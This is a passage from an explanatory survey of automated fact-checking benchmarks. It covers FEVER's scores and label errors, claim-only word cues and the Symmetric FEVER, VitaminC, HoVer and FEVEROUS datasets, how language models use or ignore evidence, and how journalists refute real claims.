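These scores are now out of date. Soon after the competition, researchers began to use pretrained transformers such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text by predicting missing words before they are trained for a particular task. *Synergizing Machine Learning & Symbolic Methods* (2024), a survey, describes systems that encoded the claim and the evidence with BERT or the similar model XLNet and passed the result to a graph neural network, which combines information along links between pieces of text. *Reasoning Over Semantic-Level Graph for Fact Checking* (2019) took this approach, using a new model to judge the claim within the usual three-stage pipeline. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) still calls retrieving evidence and then verifying the claim the dominant approach,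 and traces it to the FEVER competition.

Later results are hard to compare with those of 2018 because many papers use an easier version of the test. They leave out the NOTENOUGHINFO claims and score only the label, so a random guess is right half the time. Lewis and colleagues reached 89.5% on this version in 2020 with a model that searched Wikipedia and generated its verdict as text.

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the higher recent scores on the easier test. The system first searches DBpedia, a database of facts taken largely from Wikipedia, for the names in a claim and keeps the five most relevant entries. A language model then labels the claim. If it answers NOTENOUGHINFO, it rewrites the claim as several search queries, and the system gathers web snippets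 and tries again. On 1,000 SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, the best version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93. The database alone gave few wrong verdicts but missed many claims. Web search alone reached 0.91, so combining the two added little.

With all three labels, the same approach had an accuracy of 70.2%. If that sample contained equal numbers of each label, the system was right on only about a quarter of the NOTENOUGHINFO claims.

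Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a small language model (Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters) on all three labels. It judged claims using passages that a search program retrieved from FEVER's entire Wikipedia collection. It labeled 62% of 100 claims correctly, and 66% when the researchers repeated the test. On another 216 claims, its accuracy was 63.4%. These figures are below UNC-NLP's label accuracy in 2018, although the claims were different.

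None of these results required the system to return annotated evidence. Chen and Li (2026) did require it in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, where they used the full FEVER score on 2,000 development claims. They gave sentences from five retrieved pages to two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Average scores ranged from about 35% to 49%, depending on the model, the order of the sentences and how much text the model saw.

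Chen and Li also separated the effect of better evidence from that of better verdicts. With a short input, Qwen scored 45.17% when a word-matching program ordered the sentences and 48.55% when a neural network did. Submitting Qwen's original verdicts with the new evidence scored 47.04%, so slightly more than half of the gain came from better evidence alone. Allowing eight times as much text lowered Qwen's score from 48.55% to 46.73% and Llama's from 39.98% to 37.25%. The baseline's entailment model also did worse in 2018 when it received whole introductions instead of selected sentences.

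| Study | Labels | Is the evidence scored? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP, 2018 | Three | Yes | FEVER score 64.21% |
| Lewis and colleagues, 2020 | Two | No | Accuracy 89.5% |
| Kolli and colleagues, 2025 | Two | No | F1 0.93 |
| Kolli and colleagues, 2025 | Three | No | Accuracy 70.2% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, 2026 | Three | No | Accuracy 62–66% |
| Chen and Li, 2026 | Three | Yes | FEVER score about 35–49% |

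UNC-NLP trained its system on FEVER's own claims, while the language models in the recent studies were small and had no such training. None of the three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the year's strongest models on the full task. The table therefore doesn't show that fact checking has got worse since 2018, but the gap between results with two labels and results with three is large enough to need an explanation.

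### Claims without enough information

Pavlíček and colleagues compared their model's accuracy on FEVER when it searched the full Wikipedia collection with its accuracy in a control test, where it could search only 46 passages of annotated evidence. Accuracy in the control test was 81%. With the full collection it was lower, and nearly all of the drop was on NOTENOUGHINFO claims, where the number of correct answers fell from 24 to 6 out of 34. On claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, it fell from 57 to 56 out of 66.

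These claims were easy in the control test because the 46 passages often contained nothing about the claims' subjects. The full collection contains pages on the right subject, and when given those pages, the model tended to label the claim as supported or refuted. The baseline had a similar weakness when trained on random sentences.

High accuracy on three labels can therefore depend on what the system receives for these claims. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) reports 99.9% label accuracy, rather than a FEVER score, on validation data with all three labels. It attributes the result to FEVER's clean evidence, which it describes as substantially easier than evidence from real-world domains.

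When models give firm verdicts on NOTENOUGHINFO claims, they may be reading too much into loosely related sentences, or they may be finding evidence that the annotators missed. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check which happened in their test.

Annotators missed some evidence. After the 2018 competition, volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers reviewed sentences that the systems had submitted. According to Thorne and colleagues, the reviewers made 1,003 annotations on 618 claims. They decided that 87 claims labelled NOTENOUGHINFO should have been labelled SUPPORTED (44) or REFUTED (43), and that three other claims had the wrong label. They also found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

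The 87 mislabelled claims among the 618 sampled (14%) probably overstate the share of wrong labels overall, because the sample was not random. The organisers drew it from claims that at least one system had got wrong under the FEVER score, and the more systems had failed on a claim, the more likely it was to be chosen. If an annotator had overlooked a sentence and labelled a claim NOTENOUGHINFO, for example, every system that found the sentence and answered SUPPORTED would have counted as wrong, making the claim more likely to be sampled.

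The review could also miss errors. Volunteers looked only at sentences the systems had returned, so a wrong label stayed if no system found the decisive sentence. At least 87 of the 6,666 NOTENOUGHINFO claims in the competition's test set, or 1.3%, had the wrong label. Estimating the full error rate would require reviewing a random sample of claims, or at least correcting for each claim's chance of selection.

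Kolli and colleagues ran a newer review with a similar limitation. They chose 150 NOTENOUGHINFO claims for which their system had consistently found evidence, and asked two people and a language model whether that evidence was enough. At least one of the two people thought so in more than 70% of cases, though agreement between them was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.385). The review also allowed evidence from the web, whereas FEVER's label concerns the introductions of Wikipedia pages, so a claim could be correctly labelled NOTENOUGHINFO and still be easy to settle with a web search.

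Kolli and colleagues take their result as a reason to leave these claims out of their main comparison. This reasoning is not fully convincing, because they also acknowledge that their system cannot properly recognise when evidence is missing. A fact checker needs to do this, particularly for claims about obscure people and places.

Wrong labels and missing evidence limit how precisely FEVER can measure a good system. Where the annotators made a mistake, a system loses points for the right answer and gains them for repeating the mistake. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also found many label errors in four datasets from *TRUE*, a benchmark of factual consistency, and models scored higher on the corrected labels. On FEVER, a difference of a point or two between strong systems may reflect the annotations more than the systems' ability.

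### FEVER inside other benchmarks

Researchers have also reused FEVER's claims to test parts of a fact checker, or programs that are not fact checkers. KILT, a 2021 collection of tasks that require knowledge from Wikipedia, includes FEVER alongside question answering and other tasks. All the tasks use the same copy of Wikipedia, so a single system can attempt them all. KILT keeps only the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, so its results are two-label scores like those above.

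BEIR, also from 2021, is a search benchmark that uses FEVER's claims as queries. It scores systems on how high they rank the right Wikipedia pages, not on verdicts. Usmanova and colleagues cite its main finding, that BM25, a word-matching method closely related to TF-IDF, did better than neural search on most of the 18 datasets tested. A system can therefore do well on BEIR's version of FEVER without being able to judge whether evidence supports a claim, which is the only skill *TRUE* tests.

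More recently, researchers have used FEVER to test language model agents, which decide what to search for and when to stop. Pavlíček and colleagues compared an agent that could run up to six searches per claim with a program that searched once. On 100 FEVER claims, the agent was right on 66% and the single-search program on 62%, a difference no larger than that between two runs of the single-search program. On 714 new claims, most of them from a later adversarial version of FEVER, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single-search program, although it called the model almost nine times per claim.

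It also delivered less of the annotated evidence. Of the first 100 claims, 66 had such evidence, and the model received complete evidence for 43 of them, compared with 54 for the single search. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tian and colleagues in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER's. One likely reason is that most FEVER claims need only a sentence or two from a page whose title appears in the claim, which leaves an agent little to investigate. Poor results for agents on FEVER are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on harder claims.

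The FEVER workshop still holds competitions, but they don't always use the FEVER dataset. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes winning one that ranked systems on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that journalists had checked.

### Answering from memory

Language models may be able to judge FEVER claims without looking anything up, because their training text usually includes Wikipedia. FEVER was designed on the assumption that a system would have to look things up.

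In *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly labelled 88.70% of 6,666 SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims without any evidence. With a short summary of what Wikipedia says about the people, places and organisations in each claim, its accuracy rose to 89.34%, a gain of about 43 claims.

The overall gain was small because two larger changes partly cancelled out. With the summaries, GPT-4o correctly labelled about 175 more of the supported claims, but it also wrongly labelled about 130 more of the refuted ones as supported. The summaries gave background on the names in a claim, not the annotated evidence, so the small gain doesn't show that good evidence would help as little. The experiment also shows that a system can approach 90% on the two-label test without consulting a source.

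Smaller models had more to gain from evidence. In the tests by Kolli and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 0.80 from the claim alone and 0.92 with the database and web search. The even smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.73 without evidence. This is what one would expect if the larger models had memorized more facts, though they may also be better at judging which claims sound plausible.

A model's memory helps less with NOTENOUGHINFO, because that label depends on what Wikipedia's introductions leave out. A model trained on text about Aquinas's Five Ways could reasonably label the claim about them supported, and that answer would be scored as wrong on FEVER. A model's memory may also be too recent for facts that have changed since 2017, as with the claim about India's border. By 2020, Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper could no longer reach the evidence pages for about 4.3% of the claims they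 wanted to test on live Wikipedia.

The FEVER score offers some protection against memorized verdicts, since a system that has only memorized a verdict has no evidence sentences to submit. But the scorer doesn't check how the system reached its verdict, so a system could still attach search results to a memorized one.

A model that scores well without evidence may be relying on something other than its memory of Wikipedia. FEVER has been public since 2018, so the model may have seen some of the claims with their labels during training. It may also infer the label from the wording, since annotators often made claims false in predictable ways. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need claims whose correct label changes when the evidence does.

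## Symmetric FEVER: do models read the evidence?

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, built a set of claims whose correct label changes when the evidence changes. They suspected that systems were doing well on FEVER without using the evidence, because a BERT classifier they had trained on the claims alone reached 61.7% accuracy on the development set, where guessing gives 33.3%.

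On the same claims, but with evidence, the entailment model from the 2018 baseline had a label accuracy of 52.1%, and NSMN, the model behind UNC-NLP's winning entry, had 69.7%. NSMN's eight-point lead over the claim-only classifier doesn't cleanly measure how much evidence helps, since the classifier uses BERT, a newer and stronger model. But the lead is small enough to raise doubts about what label accuracy on FEVER measures.

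A claim-only classifier returns no evidence, so its FEVER score can't exceed 33.3% unless someone attaches a search program to it. Suppose that program were Athene's from 2018, with its evidence recall of 85.19%. If the classifier's guesses were equally accurate for every label, and no worse where the search succeeded, combining the two would give a FEVER score of roughly

61.7% × (2/3 × 85.19% + 1/3) ≈ 56%,

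within two points of Papelo's score in the competition.

### Words that give the label away

Schuster and colleagues looked for the cause in pairs of neighbouring words. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in REFUTED claims, although only about a fifth of all training claims are REFUTED. To rank such pairs they used local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

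Here w is a word pair and l is a label. The fraction compares how often the label occurs with that pair, p(l | w), with how common the label is overall, p(l). If the pair carries no information about the label, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The first factor, p(w, l), is the share of all word-pair occurrences in which this pair appears in a claim with this label. It keeps rare pairs from ranking highest. A pair that occurs only once, in a REFUTED claim, has a p(l | w) of 100% for that label but is useless to a classifier.

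The table gives p(l | w) for some of the highest-ranked pairs.

| Word pair | Label | Training | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | REFUTED | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | REFUTED | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | REFUTED | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | REFUTED | 88% | 96% |
| person who | SUPPORTED | 90% | 61% |
| at least | SUPPORTED | 72% | 48% |
| worked with | NOTENOUGHINFO | 40% | 56% |

The cues for REFUTED are the strongest, and they also appear in the development set, so a classifier that learns them in training scores higher there. The cues for SUPPORTED are weaker than they look, because 55% of the training claims have that label anyway. Schuster and colleagues estimate that such cues could affect about a third of the development set's REFUTED claims and a similar share of the SUPPORTED ones, but only 16% of the NOTENOUGHINFO ones.

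The cues come from how annotators altered claims, and discouraging the word "not" did not prevent these cues. Several of the strongest do not contain "not", which suggests that some annotators negated claims with other stock phrases.

BERT's 61.7% may reflect outside knowledge as well as word cues, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER and might have picked up facts that show a claim is false. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training a simpler claim-only model, InferSent, twice. One version started from GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers based on how words are used in a large body of text and so carry some knowledge of the world. The other started from random numbers. The first reached 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so a model with no outside knowledge beat guessing by more than 20 points, and GloVe added only about three. How much knowledge contributed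 to BERT's further 4.4 points remains unclear, since BERT may also be better at picking up cues.

### Four pairs from one claim

For their new test, Schuster and colleagues took an original claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradict the first two. Combining them gives four pairs. One group starts from the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor:

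| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | SUPPORTED |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | SUPPORTED |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | REFUTED |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | REFUTED |

(The evidence sentences also give Roth's full name and date of birth.)

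Each claim appears twice, once with each label. A claim-only classifier gives the same answer both times, so its accuracy over the four pairs is 50% whatever cues it has learned. The same is true of a classifier that uses only the evidence. A model that has memorized that Roth is English, and answers accordingly, also gets two of the four right.

The full set has 956 pairs, made from 99 SUPPORTED and 140 REFUTED originals. It leaves out NOTENOUGHINFO pairs, which Schuster and colleagues considered easy to produce. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

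The researchers then tested three models trained on FEVER. ESIM is a neural network that matches words in the claim with words in the evidence, and NSMN is a more elaborate version of ESIM. The table shows the models' accuracy on FEVER's own SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims and on the newly generated pairs.

| Model | FEVER development set | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
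| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

These scores leave out the original pairs, so the set is no longer balanced and 50% is the wrong baseline for a model that reads only the claim. A claim-only classifier that labelled the original Roth pair correctly would get only one of the other three right. If the scores cover all three new pairs in each group, a score near 58% means the models made some use of the evidence, though far less than their results on FEVER suggest.

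### Training models to ignore the cues

Writing enough symmetric pairs to train on would have been too expensive, so Schuster and colleagues reweighted the existing examples. If claims containing "did not" are nearly always labelled REFUTED, the few labelled SUPPORTED or NOTENOUGHINFO should count for more. Their method gives each training example i an extra weight αᵢ of zero or more. For each word pair, it calculates how the weighted examples containing that pair are divided among the labels. It then chooses the weights that make the largest of these shares as small as possible, with a penalty on large weights. During training, the error on example i is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ. After reweighting, REFUTED accounts for 35% of the claims containing "did not", close to an even split among three labels.

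Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On the ordinary development set, BERT lost 1.6 points and ESIM 4.8. Some loss is expected because the same cues help models on the development set, but it may be smaller than these figures suggest. Slides by Schuster and Shah (2019) report a BERT rerun in which reweighting raised accuracy on the new pairs from 57.5% to 61.6% and left the development score at about 86%. The test set is small enough for chance to affect the scores. The project's code repository, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five runs of the model without reweighting.

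In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained the claim-only classifier alongside the main model and multiplied the probabilities that the two gave to each label, a method called product of experts. When the claim-only classifier gets an example right, the combined error is small and the main model learns little from that example. The main model therefore learns most from claims whose wording is misleading. They discarded the claim-only classifier after training. Their second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's error by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the claim-only classifier gives to the correct label. An example that the classifier gets right with 90% confidence then counts for a hundredth of its normal weight.

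Both methods require someone to have noticed that the label can often be predicted from the claim alone. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, removed that requirement by replacing the claim-only classifier with a very small language model that saw both claim and evidence. They reasoned that a weak model learns the easy shortcuts first, whatever these are.

| Method, applied to BERT | New pairs | FEVER development set |
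|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Schuster and colleagues) | 58.3% → 61.6% | 86.2% → 84.6% |
| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 56.5% → 66.3% | 86.0% → 86.5% |
| Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 56.5% → 64.0% | 86.0% → 83.1% |
| Small model as guide (Sanh and colleagues) | 55.1% → 60.0% | 85.6% → 82.0% |

Product of experts did best on Symmetric FEVER, apparently without lowering the score on ordinary FEVER claims, although Sanh and colleagues report a development score of 84.5% for the same model, which would be a small drop. Even so, the model scored about 20 points lower on Symmetric FEVER than on ordinary FEVER claims.

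Training the model on some symmetric pairs works better. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, took a later version of the set, with 1,420 pairs, and used half of them to further train models already trained on FEVER. BERT's accuracy on the other half rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. The model had lost some of what it learned from FEVER, partly because the new examples contained no NOTENOUGHINFO claims. Thorne and Vlachos reduced this loss by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for FEVER, which gave 85.1% on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER. The gain on symmetric pairs may partly reflect familiarity with the format, since the training and test pairs were built in the same way.

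### Is the symmetric test fair?

Schuster and colleagues drew their original pairs from cases that NSMN had labelled correctly, because they wanted to measure a drop in performance rather than collect hard examples. This choice may exaggerate the drop. A model is more likely to be right when a claim's wording points to the right label, so the sample probably contains more of these helpful cues than FEVER as a whole, and they all become misleading once the evidence is swapped. But ESIM and BERT were not used in the selection, and their accuracy fell further than NSMN's. All three models were trained on the same claims, so their results are not fully independent, but the selection is unlikely to explain a loss of 25 points.

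Critics can also reasonably object that some of the evidence is false. Tim Roth is English, despite the invented evidence, and in other groups the invented sentences describe Telemundo as an English-language network and say that the basketball player Magic Johnson played for "the Giants and no other team". A fact-checking model should arguably reject such sentences. But FEVER's rules tell annotators to judge a claim by the selected evidence alone, and a model that can't do this will also make mistakes when facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. Stored knowledge also doesn't explain much of the drop in 2019, because ESIM, which had not been pretrained on Wikipedia's text as BERT had, lost nearly as much.

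The labels are open to a third objection. Under the rule FEVER's creators applied to "Shakira is Canadian", a sentence calling Roth an American actor does not refute the claim that he is English, so the correct label would be NOTENOUGHINFO. A model that had learned this rule would lose points for following it.

The original result's main weakness is that its size varies with the model and the version of the test. Untreated BERT scored 74.8% on the later version, against 58.3% on the first. In 2021 the larger version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, scored 87.1% on symmetric pairs after training on FEVER alone, compared with 96.5% on FEVER's own claims when given the evidence. The flaw in FEVER's claims is well established, but how much a given model depends on it has to be measured each time.

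### FEVER 2.0: claims written to break systems

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a different approach, a three-phase competition in which FEVER's creators invited people to attack the systems. "Builders" submitted systems trained on FEVER. "Breakers" each wrote up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers of the three labels, and could test small batches on eight systems twice a day. "Fixers" then used half of these claims to repair a system.

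The organisers checked the breakers' claims by hand, since a badly labelled claim fools nobody. A system's "resilience" is its average FEVER score on the attacks, weighted by how many of each breaker's claims were correct:

resilience(s) = Σₐ cₐ f(s, a) / Σₐ cₐ,

where f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on the claims of breaker a, and cₐ is the share of those claims that passed the check.

| System | FEVER score | Resilience |
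|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN (new in 2019) | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP (new in 2019) | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC-NLP | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| 2018 baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Always answering NOTENOUGHINFO would have scored about 33%, more than the 2018 winner. The ranking also changed, and Papelo, the weakest of these entries on FEVER apart from the baseline, did best.

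The attacks also showed where systems failed. The CUNLP team replaced "in 2001" with wording such as "4 years before 2005", and the average FEVER score on such claims was 27.5%. The average was 8.3% on claims that combined dates with facts from several pages. The systems chose the right label for nine paraphrased claims 43% of the time, but no system found the right evidence for any of these claims, so they all scored zero on them.

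FEVER 2.0 was harder than FEVER, but it did not target claim-only bias. Most attacks tested whether systems could search, do arithmetic and combine facts. The samples were small, with 9 to 130 claims per type of attack. Only one team, CUNLP, entered the repair phase, and it raised its system's resilience by 3.7 points using attacks it had designed itself.

### VitaminC: evidence that really changed

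Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C!*, answered the complaint about false evidence by taking contradictory sentences from Wikipedia's revision history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new versions of the sentence are nearly identical but support different claims. In March 2020, for instance, an editor raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The new sentence supports the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the old one refutes it.

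The team collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each edit, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. This produced 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. The team added another 163,180 pairs by rewriting FEVER's evidence by hand, as in the symmetric test, so a third of VitaminC is synthetic.

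A small ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when researchers replaced the evidence with a version that called for a different verdict. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. For the larger ALBERT model, the addition raised accuracy on pairs from real revisions from 58.6% to 88.9%, while accuracy on FEVER fell from 96.5% to 96.1%. The larger model also reached 94.8% on symmetric pairs. Adding data in which FEVER's cues don't work helped more than the debiasing methods, which tried to make models unlearn those cues, and it reduced accuracy on FEVER less.

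VitaminC supplies a single sentence of evidence with each claim, so it does not test search. It is also weighted heavily towards figures, because editors update these most often. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that about 47% of real revisions change a number, and finds 5,227 cases in the test set where one claim gets opposite labels solely because a number in the evidence changed. A model could become very good at comparing numbers and remain poor at other tasks, such as noticing that a source has been quoted out of context.

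### HoVer: claims that need several pages

One Wikipedia page is enough to check most FEVER claims. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a set of about 26,000 claims that each require two to four pages. They started with question-answer pairs that already combined information from two pages and rewrote them as claims, such as one about the racing driver Patrick Carpentier and the Ford Fusion. Annotators then replaced a name with a description from another page, so that "Patrick Carpentier" became the rookie of the year in the 1997 season of CART, an American racing series. A program must then find the page on that season to identify Carpentier.

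Simple search often fails to find every page needed to check a claim. The 100 pages that TF-IDF ranked highest included all the necessary ones for 80% of the two-page claims but only 16% of the four-page claims.

Jiang and colleagues limited the negation cue by including only some of the negated claims, of which 60% contain no explicit negation word. Even so, a BERT classifier given only the claims scored 63.7% on a development set where guessing gives 50%, compared with 81.2% when it was given all the correct evidence. The claims still contain cues, though weaker ones than FEVER's.

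Jiang and colleagues also merged HoVer's REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO labels into NOT-SUPPORTED. When a second annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels had matched, mostly because people disagreed about which of these two applied. For example, one claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence was that the English director Christopher Nolan made the film in question. This may not refute the claim, because Bale might have made another film that year. Merging the two labels raised agreement to 90%.

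With two labels, a system can often be right without finding any evidence. One version of the full system, which had to search for its evidence, labelled 73.7% of the development claims correctly. It gave both a correct label and at least one relevant sentence from every page needed for only 14.5% of the claims, so about four in five of its correct labels rested on incomplete evidence. People did both for 81% of a sample.

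### FEVEROUS: watching for cues during annotation

*FEVEROUS* went furthest in removing the cues. Its 87,026 claims are on average more than twice as long as FEVER's, and the evidence may be sentences or table cells from anywhere on a Wikipedia page. Throughout annotation, the team checked for words in the claims that were strongly associated with a label, and found none. A BERT classifier given only the claims had an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for always choosing the most common label.

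| Dataset | Claim-only BERT | Most common label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.7% | 33.3% | 28.4 points |
| HoVer | 63.7% | 50% | 13.7 points |
| FEVEROUS | 58% | 56% | 2 points |

The three accuracies are close together, and the improvement shows only when they are compared with guessing. The last row deserves some caution because one label covers 56% of the claims, so a classifier can learn real cues for the other labels and gain little accuracy from them. Balanced accuracy would be a stricter check.

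FEVEROUS also changed two of FEVER's rules. NOTENOUGHINFO claims now come with the most relevant evidence the annotator could find, so a system can't identify them by their lack of evidence. Annotators also had to label a claim REFUTED if, given the evidence, they thought the claim would have misled them. "Shakira is Canadian" is therefore REFUTED in FEVEROUS. This second rule is closer to how people ordinarily read, but it depends more on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention.

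Only 5% of claims in the dataset are labelled NOTENOUGHINFO, though the share is 19% in the test set. This label was still the hardest to predict. With the correct evidence supplied, the best baseline model had an F1 score of 0.89 on supported claims, 0.87 on refuted claims and 0.34 on NOTENOUGHINFO claims. When the baseline also had to search for evidence, it found complete evidence for 29% of the test claims, and for 18% it also gave the right label.

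FEVEROUS is a much better test of whether a program uses evidence, but annotators wrote its claims for the dataset, one sentence at a time. The paper describes this as a substantial simplification of real claims. One omission is cherry-picking, where every fact is accurate but the selection is misleading.

### Do recent language models still do it?

The models in these studies learned the cues from a dataset's training claims. Current language models usually get only an instruction and a claim, so they have had less chance to learn that "did not" predicts REFUTED in FEVER. They may instead answer from memory, as GPT-4o could for almost nine in ten of FEVER's supported and refuted claims.

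Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models with and without the correct evidence. They used two labels, and equal numbers of each, so guessing gives 50%. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Model | HoVer, claim only | HoVer, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
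| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 53% | 63% | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 64% | 65% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 58% | 63% | 62% | 82% |

The models clearly used the evidence on FEVEROUS, where it raised their scores by 18 to 20 points. On HoVer it raised them by only 1 to 10 points, and all three models did much worse than the far smaller BERT model trained on that dataset. The labels may be part of the reason, because the researchers changed HoVer's NOT-SUPPORTED label to "refutes", although the evidence for many of these claims doesn't show that they are false, only fails to show that they are true.

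A model may not use the evidence it is given. Bernardelle and colleagues hid the correct evidence in an unrelated text, Wikipedia's article on llamas. When the evidence was in the middle of about 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy on FEVEROUS was 52%, ten points lower than with no evidence. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did better with the evidence than without it, wherever the evidence was placed. These models are weaker than the leading systems of 2026, which may well do better.

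Other studies differ on how much evidence affects a verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) used slanted prompts to make Llama 3.1 search for different evidence. About half the documents it retrieved changed, but its verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4%. The paper interprets this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the verdicts did not depend much on the documents, or that different documents contained the same facts. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), by contrast, found that evidence did change verdicts. When given passages from real studies that did not support a false health claim, models became more likely to call the claim true, and failed to detect the gap between the studies' findings and the claim.

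The objection that symmetric pairs contradict real facts is stronger for these models than for ESIM. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that language models often ignore a premise that conflicts with their prior knowledge, even when asked to reason from it. A model that rejects "Roth is an American actor" may have processed the sentence correctly but relied on its prior knowledge instead. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore records the model's initial verdict without evidence, then presents fabricated evidence for the opposite label.

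Whether disbelief counts as an error depends on the instructions. That study's prompt lets the model use both the evidence and its own knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tells models to judge strictly by the evidence, then removes the evidence and examines whether their internal states come to resemble those of a model answering from general knowledge. The paper's proposed training method reduced this drift, but it helped less on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate change claims whose evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources.

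## AVeriTeC: claims that journalists checked

Most false claims in FEVER, HoVer and FEVEROUS began as true statements that an annotator altered, so Wikipedia often contains a sentence that contradicts them. Such a sentence seldom exists for a false rumour. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) illustrates the difference with two claims. A program can refute FEVER's "Telemundo is an English-language television network" by finding a page that describes the network as Spanish-language. No similar evidence existed against a rumour that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Journalists would probably have reported this if it had been true, but nobody had a reason to write that it was not happening.

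PolitiFact refuted the rumour by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. PolitiFact's article then provided the missing counter-evidence for anyone who looked up the claim later.

### Refuting a claim through its source

Glockner and colleagues use the term "global counter-evidence" for evidence that makes a claim impossible, such as official statistics that rule out a politician's figure. Other refutations need a "source guarantee", the assurance that the evidence is, or describes, what the claimant relied on. For example, one false claim said that a protest in the Netherlands was against COVID-19 measures, when the protesters were objecting to gas extraction. An accurate report of the gas protest doesn't contradict this claim by itself, because there could have been two protests. A checker also has to know that both accounts are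 about the same event.

To see how often journalists depend on such knowledge, the researchers read the fact checks of 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that called for other skills, such as spotting a manipulated image, and sorted the rest by the main method the journalists had used to refute them.

| Main method of refutation | Claims | Share |
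|---|---|---|
| Showing that the claimant's source or reasoning did not support the claim | 35 | 46.7% |
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% |
| Tracing the claim to a source that is not credible, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

The journalists used methods that need a source guarantee for 49 of the 75 claims. A program built for FEVER searches for text that resembles the claim, so it can find only global counter-evidence, which the journalists mainly relied on for about a quarter of the claims. Connecting a document about squalene with the rumour about sharks would require some prior idea of where the rumour went wrong.

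Fact-checkers can't tell from a claim's wording which method will work. No comparable official statistics existed for the claim that "90% of rural women and 55% of all women are illiterate ...", although it looks like one that such statistics could settle. The journalists refuted it by showing that the figures came from a ten-year-old American aid document.

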